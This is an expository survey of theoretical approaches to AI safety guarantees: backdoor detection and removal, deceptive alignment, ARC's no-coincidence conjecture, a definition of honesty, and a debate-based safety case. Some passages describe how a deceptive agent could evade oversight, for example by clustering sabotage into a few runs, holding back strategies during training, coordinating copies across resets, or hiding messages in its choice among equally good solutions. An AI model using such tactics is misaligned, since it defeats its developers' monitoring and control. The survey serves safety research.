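These numbers are discouraging for large networks. The VC dimension d of a standard neural network grows at least in proportion to its number of weights. If d is 100 billion, an attacker that may change the output on one input in 100 billion can limit every defender's chance of success to about ½. The learning algorithm in the proof also takes exponential time.

### What an efficient defender can do

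An efficient defender can use the same strategy if it has a fast learning algorithm. A class of functions is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can, with high probability, closely approximate any function in the class from random examples. Christiano and colleagues prove that every such class is efficiently defendable, provided ε is below some inverse polynomial.

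A class of functions can be defended without being efficiently learnable, at least when all programs can query a random oracle. Consider a class of 2ⁿ random functions. Any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid f\* and the defender can accept everything. Yet no efficient algorithm can learn a random function from examples.

Decision trees are a more natural case in which defence is easier than learning. A decision tree reads one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to count the bits read. Suppose trees have at most 1,024 leaves, ε is below 2⁻³² (about one in four billion), and the defender rejects any input for which the tree reads 16 or more bits. A random input reaches any particular leaf at that depth with probability at most 2⁻¹⁶, so a tree with no hidden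 trigger reads 16 or more bits on at most 1,024/2¹⁶ = 1/64 of inputs.

For the backdoored tree, suppose f reaches its output on the trigger after a questions and f\* after b. At least a fraction 2^−(a+b) of all inputs give the same answers as the trigger to all those questions, and f and f\* differ on all of those inputs. So 2^−(a+b) is at most ε, which means a + b is greater than 32. For at least 63/64 of triggers, a is below 16, so b is above 16 and the defender wins by rejecting. The defender evaluates the tree only once.

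Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because it examines how the function reaches its output. Such a defence may be harder to find for other classes. One idea for logical formulas is to look for gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs, but Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this approach. It differs from a simpler formula on only one input, yet each of its gates receives every possible combination of values on at least an eighth of random inputs.

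Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. Neural networks with enough layers can imitate any such circuit, so this definition cannot yield a general defence for networks. The remaining task is to find narrower classes that can be defended. The Alignment Project calls it a central theoretical challenge to identify a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

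### Removing a trigger without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues want a procedure that gives a safe answer whether or not the input is a trigger, without trying to recognise triggers. They compare it to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

Suppose the right answer to an input x is 7x modulo 101, and a supplier's model is correct except on the input 10, where the answer should be 70. To find that answer without asking about 10 itself, the user picks a random number, say 33, and asks the model about 33 and about 10 − 33, which is 78 modulo 101. The model answers 29 and 41, which add up to 70. Each of the two questions, taken alone, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. So if the model is wrong on at most 1 per cent of inputs, both answers are right at least 98 per cent of the time, wherever the supplier placed the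 errors. The user repeats this and takes the most common result.

The lecture notes *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026) describe how to extend this to polynomials of degree d in modular arithmetic. The user draws a random line through the input, queries the model at d + 1 other points on the line, and uses its outputs to compute the polynomial's value at the input. Each attempt succeeds with probability at least 2/3 if the model is wrong on at most 1/(3(d + 1)) of inputs.

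Goldwasser and colleagues had to change the method for ordinary real numbers, because subtracting a random point can lead outside the region where the model is accurate. They choose points on a line through the input so that each point, taken alone, is uniformly distributed over the region. For functions close to linear, their guarantee is that for every model that is accurate on most inputs, and for every input x\*,

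Pr[|answer − g(x\*)| > δ] is negligible,

where g is a clean function defined without reference to the suspect model. The supplier may have unlimited computing power, and the proof needs no hardness assumption. The number of repetitions serves as a security parameter. The defender's work grows in proportion to it while the chance of failure shrinks exponentially.

This guarantee covers every input the attacker might choose, whereas Christiano and colleagues need a random trigger. In return, Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the attacker controls only the model, and that the true answers have a known structure. They cover three kinds of function:

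| True answers are close to | What the defender gets | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A linear function of n numbers | A safe answer to one input at a time | In the basic version, errors grow by a factor of up to 20n |
| A polynomial of degree d in n numbers | A safe answer to one input at a time | Errors grow by a factor of order (nd²)ᵈ |
| A "Fourier-heavy" function of n bits, such as a decision tree about log n questions deep | A complete clean model | Needs some clean samples |

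For a cubic polynomial in 1,000 variables, (nd²)ᵈ is about 700 billion, so the suspect model must already be extremely accurate. The method has a real advantage for linear functions, because the number of queries to the model doesn't grow with n, while learning the function from scratch takes a number of samples proportional to n.

Language models are not close to any of these. To use the method on a medical question, someone would have to reconstruct the answer from answers to random questions, and nobody knows how to do that. Alam and Saalmann list as an open problem whether natural language has any structure of this sort.

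Another method, randomized smoothing, needs less structure. It runs the model on many slightly altered copies of the input and takes the majority answer. But an attacker targeting a particular input can corrupt the model's answers on all nearby inputs, with almost no effect on its overall accuracy.

### Flagging an input or answering it well

Developers often put a filter in front of a model to block dangerous prompts. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025, revised 2026) reports a 2025 proof by Ball and colleagues that harmful prompts can be computationally indistinguishable from harmless ones for every efficient filter. A defender may still be able to answer such a prompt properly.

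*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025), an earlier version of the same paper, compares detection and mitigation for inputs designed to fool a model. Detection means flagging the input, and mitigation means giving a correct answer, perhaps with extra work after the input arrives. The paper proves that the two are equivalent for classification. Each input has only one right label, so if a more careful computation disagrees with the model, the defender has detected a problem.

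That argument fails for generative tasks, because two good summaries of the same report may not share a sentence. Under cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task for which a defender can mitigate attacks but cannot detect them.

The revised paper shows that computing after the input arrives can achieve what no fixed model can. In its example, each question gives a position in a long calculation that parallel computing can't shorten much. For a question at step ℓ, a correct answer gives any position at least √ℓ steps further on, with a proof that it is right. Encryption hides from the model how far along each question is. If training takes 10¹² steps, an attacker can feed the model's answers back as new questions and, after a couple of million rounds, reach one the model can't answer. A defender that starts work after seeing that question can answer it by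 continuing the calculation for about a million steps.

Gluch and colleagues connect this to experiments by Zaremba and others, in which reasoning models resisted many kinds of attack better when they were given more computing time. The theorem shows that extra computation can help in principle, but its defender runs a separate, certified calculation instead of using the trained model. Gluch and colleagues also cite experiments showing that the gains can reverse if the attacker sees the model's reasoning.

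Simple classes are easier to defend, as in the backdoor game. Gluch and others proved in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* that tasks of bounded VC dimension allow defences against all attackers.

### Planted triggers and ordinary training

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model learns to cooperate only when subtle cues suggest it is in training. The original function represents a fully cooperative model, the backdoored function represents the deceptive model, and the trigger represents an input on which the deceptive model stops cooperating.

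"Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation" notes that the analogy breaks down because the trigger is chosen at random in the game, whereas a deceptive model's triggers would come from its architecture and training data. It also describes defences that relearn the function as unsatisfactory, because a similar learning process would have produced the deception. It describes mechanistic defences as more promising, since they might detect how the model works out whether it is in training.

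They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the functions used in the proof of their negative result. They find it much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers still struggle to reverse engineer networks. But developers have the training data and a record of the whole training process, which the defender in the game lacks. In the proof, a defender who knew the secret used to build the backdoored function could easily detect the trigger.

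A common reply to such proofs is that their models are contrived. Quanta Magazine (2023) noted that the 2022 work on undetectable backdoors focuses on relatively simple models. According to Alam and Saalmann, the result covers any classifier if the defender can only query it, but only a limited class of models if the defender can read the model's program. In Math Institutes' *Finding vulnerabilities in machine learning*, Or Zamir, who worked on the 2022 paper, says that models could be "intentionally designed" to be biased without anyone being able to tell.

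The strength of the reply depends on who trains the model. The proofs show that no efficient detector works for every model, but they don't show how often training produces an undetectable trigger by itself. A developer who trains a model with trusted code therefore has little reason to expect one of these constructions. The tax office does have a reason, because its supplier might build one deliberately, and so does a developer who lets an untrusted AI system write the training code. The same reply applies to the positive theorems, whose linear functions and small decision trees resemble a language model no more closely than these constructions do.

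The Alignment Project suggests one way to narrow the gap. Most encryption needs large circuits, so the project asks whether the hardness results would change for a model made of a small, understandable circuit that calls on parts nobody fully understands.

A buyer can also try to prevent the supplier from planting a trigger by asking for a succinct argument that it followed an agreed training procedure. Alam and Saalmann note that large models would need much more efficient versions of this technique, and that it doesn't stop a supplier from using false training data. It also wouldn't reveal a trigger that arose from honest training.

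## What an alignment proof could assume

Security proofs for encryption and signatures assume that a problem such as factoring is hard. Villa and colleagues proved a reduction for AI systems, but it assumes that the system's own parts are secure, so a proof of good behaviour still needs a further assumption. Ideally, this would be a simple public claim that any model's misbehaviour would disprove.

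The hardness of factoring is a good assumption for a security proof for three reasons. Anyone who can factor large numbers can show it by publishing two primes, which a laptop can check in a moment. Outsiders have tried for centuries to factor large numbers efficiently. And a reduction such as Rabin's turns a successful forger into a factoring algorithm, so breaking the scheme would refute the assumption.

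Newer assumptions often fail once outsiders try to refute them. In 2026, six researchers presented a hypothesis about how efficiently one can write certain polynomials. *Low-Norm Nullstellensatz Hypothesis for the AND Code is False* (Jin, 2026) refuted it the same year with a counterexample whose core idea came from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The hypothesis was precise enough for one counterexample to refute it, unlike most claims about AI behaviour.

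### Cryptographic assumptions

The usual cryptographic assumptions are easy to state and people have tested them widely, but most misbehaviour would not refute them. For example, a model can fake an experimental result without factoring large numbers.

Cryptography can protect part of a check. In one of Chen and colleagues' protocols, a hash function keeps the prover from changing its recorded answers, but only human judgement can establish whether those answers are right.

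Hardness can also work in the model's favour, as it does with obfuscated arguments and hidden triggers. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives another example. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. It scrambles programs so that, when two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient observer can tell which one was scrambled. If a model's weights could be scrambled like this, analysing the finished model would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC, which looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave, therefore plans to watch the training process and record structure as it forms.

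### The no-coincidence conjecture

ARC's plan depends on there being an explanation to record. In *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), ARC's Neyman starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For example, if 11 per cent of the digits of π were 3s, someone ought to be able to explain why. Neyman defines "coincidence" and "reason" exactly for reversible circuits, whose gates lose no information, so the output always determines the input.

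Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits. It has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that some polynomial-time algorithm V, which reads a circuit and an advice string, meets two conditions:

1. For every circuit C with property P, there is an advice string, of length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept.
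2. For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes V accept.

A random circuit here has n² layers of n gates. Each gate takes three bits and applies a random rearrangement of the eight possible patterns.

Property P is extremely unlikely to hold by chance. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has roughly a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that does too, so we would expect about 1,024 such inputs. If the circuit behaves like a random rearrangement of all 30-bit strings, the chance of finding none is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. But some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns ten final zeros into ten final ones, and the advice string could state this.

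The advice doesn't have to prove that the circuit has property P. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the others with no visible pattern. The same estimate gives it about a 37 per cent chance of having property P. V must accept all such circuits that have the property, so it will probably accept many that lack it. The conjecture allows this because such circuits are rare. If the second condition covered every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that whenever an instance of an NP problem has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Most theorists, including those at ARC, think this is false.

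Getting the statement right took several attempts. In an early version, the coincidence was that a circuit outputs 1 on every input, but V could test this on a few random inputs and ignore the advice. The discussion under *A computational no-coincidence principle* describes another problem. If the random circuits used only Toffoli gates, which flip one bit when two others are both 1, every circuit would map the all-zeros input to itself. No circuit would then have property P, so V could satisfy the statement by rejecting everything.

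### Testing the conjecture

Nobody can refute the conjecture by exhibiting a single circuit, because it claims only that some V exists. Refuting a particular V is easier. Someone could draw 1,000 random circuits and publish advice that V accepts for 100 of them, when the conjecture allows about ten. Showing that V wrongly rejects a circuit is harder, because it requires proof that the circuit has property P and that V accepts no advice for it. Neyman suspects that the conjecture, if true, can be neither proved nor disproved from the standard axioms of mathematics.

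Few people have tried. Neyman reports that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false, and that small circuits with property P always had very obvious structure in ARC's experiments, which is weak evidence about large circuits. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* (2025), by an outsider, shows that the conjecture implies stronger versions of itself under a plausible extra assumption, which gives opponents more ways to try to disprove it.

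Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, bring the question closer to AI by replacing circuits with randomly initialised neural networks, and property P with the property that no input in a given set makes every output negative. This is a coincidence only if the network's outputs for different inputs are nearly independent. They show that in deep and very wide networks this happens exactly when the activation function, which each artificial neuron applies to its input, is nonlinear and averages zero over a normal distribution. The average of the common activation function ReLU is not zero, but subtracting about 0.4 from the function makes it so. They take no position on whether the conjecture is true. They argue that its truth would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure, but that if it is false,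 inscrutable circuits may be common and AI models probably contain some.

A misbehaving model would not refute either form of the conjecture, because misbehaviour can have an explanation too. ARC wants an algorithm to use the explanation to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe. For that, the explanation must both exist and be possible to find. ARC now works mainly on a different claim, the matching sampling principle.

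*Competing with sampling* (2025) states it roughly as follows. For every type of network there is an estimator that reads the weights and a short explanation, then estimates the network's average output at least as accurately as averaging 1/ε² random runs, in about the same time. The estimator must also be "mechanistic", meaning that its method never relies on untested inputs resembling tested ones. ARC has no formal definition of this word. In one version, a second algorithm builds the explanation while the network trains, using about as much computation as the training.

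Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with probability one in a million. Estimating its probability by sampling would take around 10¹⁸ runs. An algorithm given this explanation of the catastrophe can estimate the probability of each event separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results. But if a single trigger causes all three events, the true probability could be one in a million instead of 10⁻¹⁸, so the explanation has to be correct about whether the events are independent.

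If ARC had a specific estimator, a model that misbehaved far more often than estimated would be evidence against it. This is closer to how a forger refutes the hardness of factoring. But the principle is too weak for rare events. Sampling's typical error for an event of probability p is about ε√p, which is larger than p whenever p is below ε². With a budget of a million runs, an estimator could estimate zero for every catastrophe rarer than one in a million and still match sampling. ARC expects estimators that match sampling everywhere to do far better than sampling on trained networks, which have much more structure, but that is a further assumption.

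A former ARC researcher raised another problem in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations*. Some facts, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack", have no deeper explanation inside the network, so an explanation must take them as given. It might also take as given that the model behaves well when asked, and so could miss deception. Someone at ARC replied in 2026 that only facts about the outside data will be taken as given, and that the method will favor simple ones. That would count against assuming "this model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the model itself.

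ARC's researchers do not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of turning structure into advice. "A Mike's-Eye View" calls continued failure to find good toy examples a "huge red flag". The method also needs a mathematical function that scores the model's behaviour, and the same piece calls the question of what to align a model to the most neglected part of the plan.

### A definition of honesty

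Honesty may be easier to define than good behaviour in general. Current theorems about debate are meant to guarantee correct answers, so they guarantee nothing about questions that no debater can answer correctly. For these questions, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) would like a weaker guarantee, that the model gives its actual best guess. Its research agenda, *Computational Complexity Theory*, offers an "initial guess" at a definition. Let M be the computation that a debate is meant to check, including its questions to people. Honesty means that every small circuit built from the model's available strategies is at most O(ε) better than chance at telling correct runs of M from incorrect ones.

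An alignment proof could assume that an honest model makes only mistakes it had no way to spot. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and a small circuit flags 60 of the 100 wrong answers and 45 of the 900 right ones. Shown an equal mix of right and wrong answers, the circuit is correct with probability ½ × 0.60 + ½ × 0.95 = 0.775, which is an advantage of 0.55. The model could have run the same check, so it should have known that many of its wrong answers were doubtful.

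The definition is too strict if read literally. A model that is good at history and bad at long multiplication would count as dishonest, because a circuit could predict the model's mistakes from the topic. One fix would be to let the model state a probability for each answer and require outcome indistinguishability, with small circuits as the tests.

A critic can refute the claim that a model is honest in this sense by publishing a circuit that picks out its mistakes, if someone can establish which answers were wrong. For questions beyond human ability, there may be nobody who can. Deliberate lying would usually violate the definition. Even if a model used a secret key to decide when to lie, one of the small circuits would have that key written into it and could pick out the lies. But an auditor might have no way to find this circuit, just as nobody knew how to write the short program that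 prints a collision in SHA-256.

Outsiders have had little to attack so far. Besides a definition, a proof would need to assume that a particular training method produces honest models.

### A theorem joined to empirical premises

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) shows what such premises might look like. A safety case gives the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. This one is for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human work, and returns something like a research paper. Developers then reset the data centre. The main worry is that the agent will sabotage the research, for example by faking data.

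The developers train the agent with prover–estimator debate and continue training it while it works. Their argument has four main claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither can gain much by changing its strategy.
2. At such an equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below ε during use.
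4. An agent with error rate ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The theorem about debate supports parts of the first two claims. It shows that suitable debaters exist and that, under certain conditions, playing well means giving mostly correct answers. The rest depends on these premises, for which Buhl and colleagues suggest most of the tests:

| Premise | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Training reaches the right equilibrium | Check that further training brings little gain and that the answers look reasonable |
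| The debaters don't hold back good strategies | Fix the prover, train the estimator further, and see whether the prover's score drops |
| Judging every branch of a debate would give true answers | Search for false claims that survive, for instance because a word changes meaning between subclaims |
| Human judges make few systematic errors | Hold debates on mathematical questions with known answers |
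| The AI that simulates the judges answers as they would | Compare its answers with new human ones, and test its ability to deceive |
| Small errors rarely change the conclusion | Alter some answers to subclaims and recompute the conclusion |
| The agent doesn't get worse between updates | Check that updates are frequent and reach every copy |
| Sabotage takes many bad actions | Have experts try to do it with few |

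Holding back is a problem because training can reward only what a model tries. If a debater never uses a certain counterargument, training may appear to have converged even though the best strategy remains unused. Buhl and colleagues call this a major gap and know of no robust way to rule it out. Developers could test their detection methods on models trained to hold back deliberately, but a model that learned to hold back by itself might be harder to catch.

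The proof probably depends most on the premise about human judges. If that premise fails, a debater that explores every strategy will only get better at exploiting the judges' errors. Repeating the debate may not help. In the sketch, the final paper has to pass n separate debates. If each of ten debates had an independent 50 per cent chance of exposing a false result, the result would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving all ten. But a false result that exploits a bias shared by all the judges could survive every time. UK AISI notes that human biases are highly correlated across judges and over time.

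The premise that small errors rarely change the conclusion carries less weight, because its failure would mainly make the agent less useful.

The last premise in the table is sensitive to how errors are spread across runs. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1 per cent, an average of ten bad actions, and sabotage requires 30 bad actions in one run. If errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more in one run is about one in four million. But an agent that chooses when to err could keep the same average by making 30 bad actions in every third run and none in the others. The premise therefore needs a limit on errors within each run. Buhl and colleagues also warn that copies of the agent might coordinate across runs even after a reset.

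The argument applies only when stakes are low. If one decision can do at most ρ of damage and k decisions pass before retraining, then ρk must be small compared with everything at stake. With 1,000 decisions between updates and at most $100 of damage from each, the developer risks up to $100,000. The argument doesn't cover cases where a single action could do irreversible harm, because retraining would come too late.

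If the theorem is correct and the argument has no gaps, an agent's misbehavior would show that at least one premise was false. The no-coincidence conjecture lacks this link between misbehavior and a false premise. But the misbehavior wouldn't show which premise had failed. The premises also concern one model, one group of judges and one setting, so a developer with a new model would have to repeat most of these tests, whereas evidence about factoring supports every scheme that relies on it.

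Outsiders have tested some of the premises in small experiments. Debate helped judges when the debaters had information the judges lacked, but so far it has not helped when the debaters had little or no extra information. A developer could invite tougher tests by publishing questions with sealed answers and paying anyone who gets the judges to accept a false answer. Failed attempts would then be evidence for the premises, just as failed attempts to find a fast factoring method are evidence that factoring is hard. That evidence would hold only until a more persuasive model appeared.

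Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument is not strong with current techniques, and they would combine it with other evidence, such as tests of the model's behaviour. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more broadly. Engineers in established safety-critical industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, while AI researchers have mostly presented it as a justification after development is over.

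### Is a guarantee against every strategy possible?

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) considers a universal alignment verifier, an algorithm that decides for any program whether its behaviour is safe on every input. A standard argument shows that no such algorithm exists. Suppose a program that never produces any output counts as safe. For any computation, we can write a program that runs it and then, if it finishes, does something unsafe. This program is safe exactly when the computation never finishes, so the verifier could decide whether any given computation finishes, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do.

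This rules out less than it seems to. A developer needs a guarantee about only one system, and can reject any system that nobody can certify, even if it is safe. Cryptographers can't decide whether an arbitrary program is a secure cipher either, but they prove theorems about ciphers they have designed. A neural network that runs for a fixed number of steps always finishes, so in principle a developer could test it on every possible input. The obstacles are that there are far too many inputs to test, and that nobody designs a trained network the way people design a cipher.

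Others object that such a guarantee is needlessly strong, because training will never find most of the strategies it covers. Buhl and colleagues treat every remaining error as the worst one possible, although they think it plausible that people catch severe errors more often than minor ones. Dropping the worst-case assumption would make many more systems acceptable, but the developer would then have to know how the agent's errors are distributed. In the sabotage example, the rate could be one run in four million or one in three, depending on that distribution.

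### Stronger optimizers

A guarantee proved today may also fail against future models. Cryptographers respond to faster attackers with longer keys, and debate has a partial equivalent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct the estimator by repeatedly playing the prover against itself, so a stronger prover leads to a stronger estimator. Proofs that hold against provers with unlimited computing power don't depend on the prover's algorithms.

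Human judges, however, don't improve as quickly as the AI systems they judge. Buhl and colleagues limit their argument to systems that are only slightly superhuman, partly because a much more capable system might manipulate its own training. Continued training during use could also make the agent more capable, so that sabotage takes ten bad actions instead of 30. The developer would have to repeat the tests as the agent improves and stop using it when a premise of the argument no longer holds.

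### What the model of the interaction omits

A proof about debate covers the answers that the debaters argue over, but an agent can do harm without giving a false answer. UK AISI describes a case in which a model can choose among many equally good solutions, all of which would pass a debate about whether they are correct. If there are 1,024, the model can use its choice to send a hidden ten-bit message to another copy of itself, or it can pick the solution that is easiest to attack later.

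Cryptographers met a similar problem when attackers began to use decryption requests and timings, and responded by adding these to the security game. UK AISI wants methods that make the model choose at random among equally good solutions. Requiring the solution's text to have a particular hash value would not ensure this, because with a ten-bit hash the model could keep its chosen solution and reword the text about a thousand times until the hash matched. UK AISI lists finding a better method as an open problem.

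Developers can also change the real system to fit the proof, as Buhl and colleagues do by keeping the agent offline and resetting the data centre. This makes the proof more relevant but adds premises, including that the agent can't interfere with the reset. Their sketch also assumes that its list of possible failures is complete, and its only evidence for this is experts' attempts to think of others.
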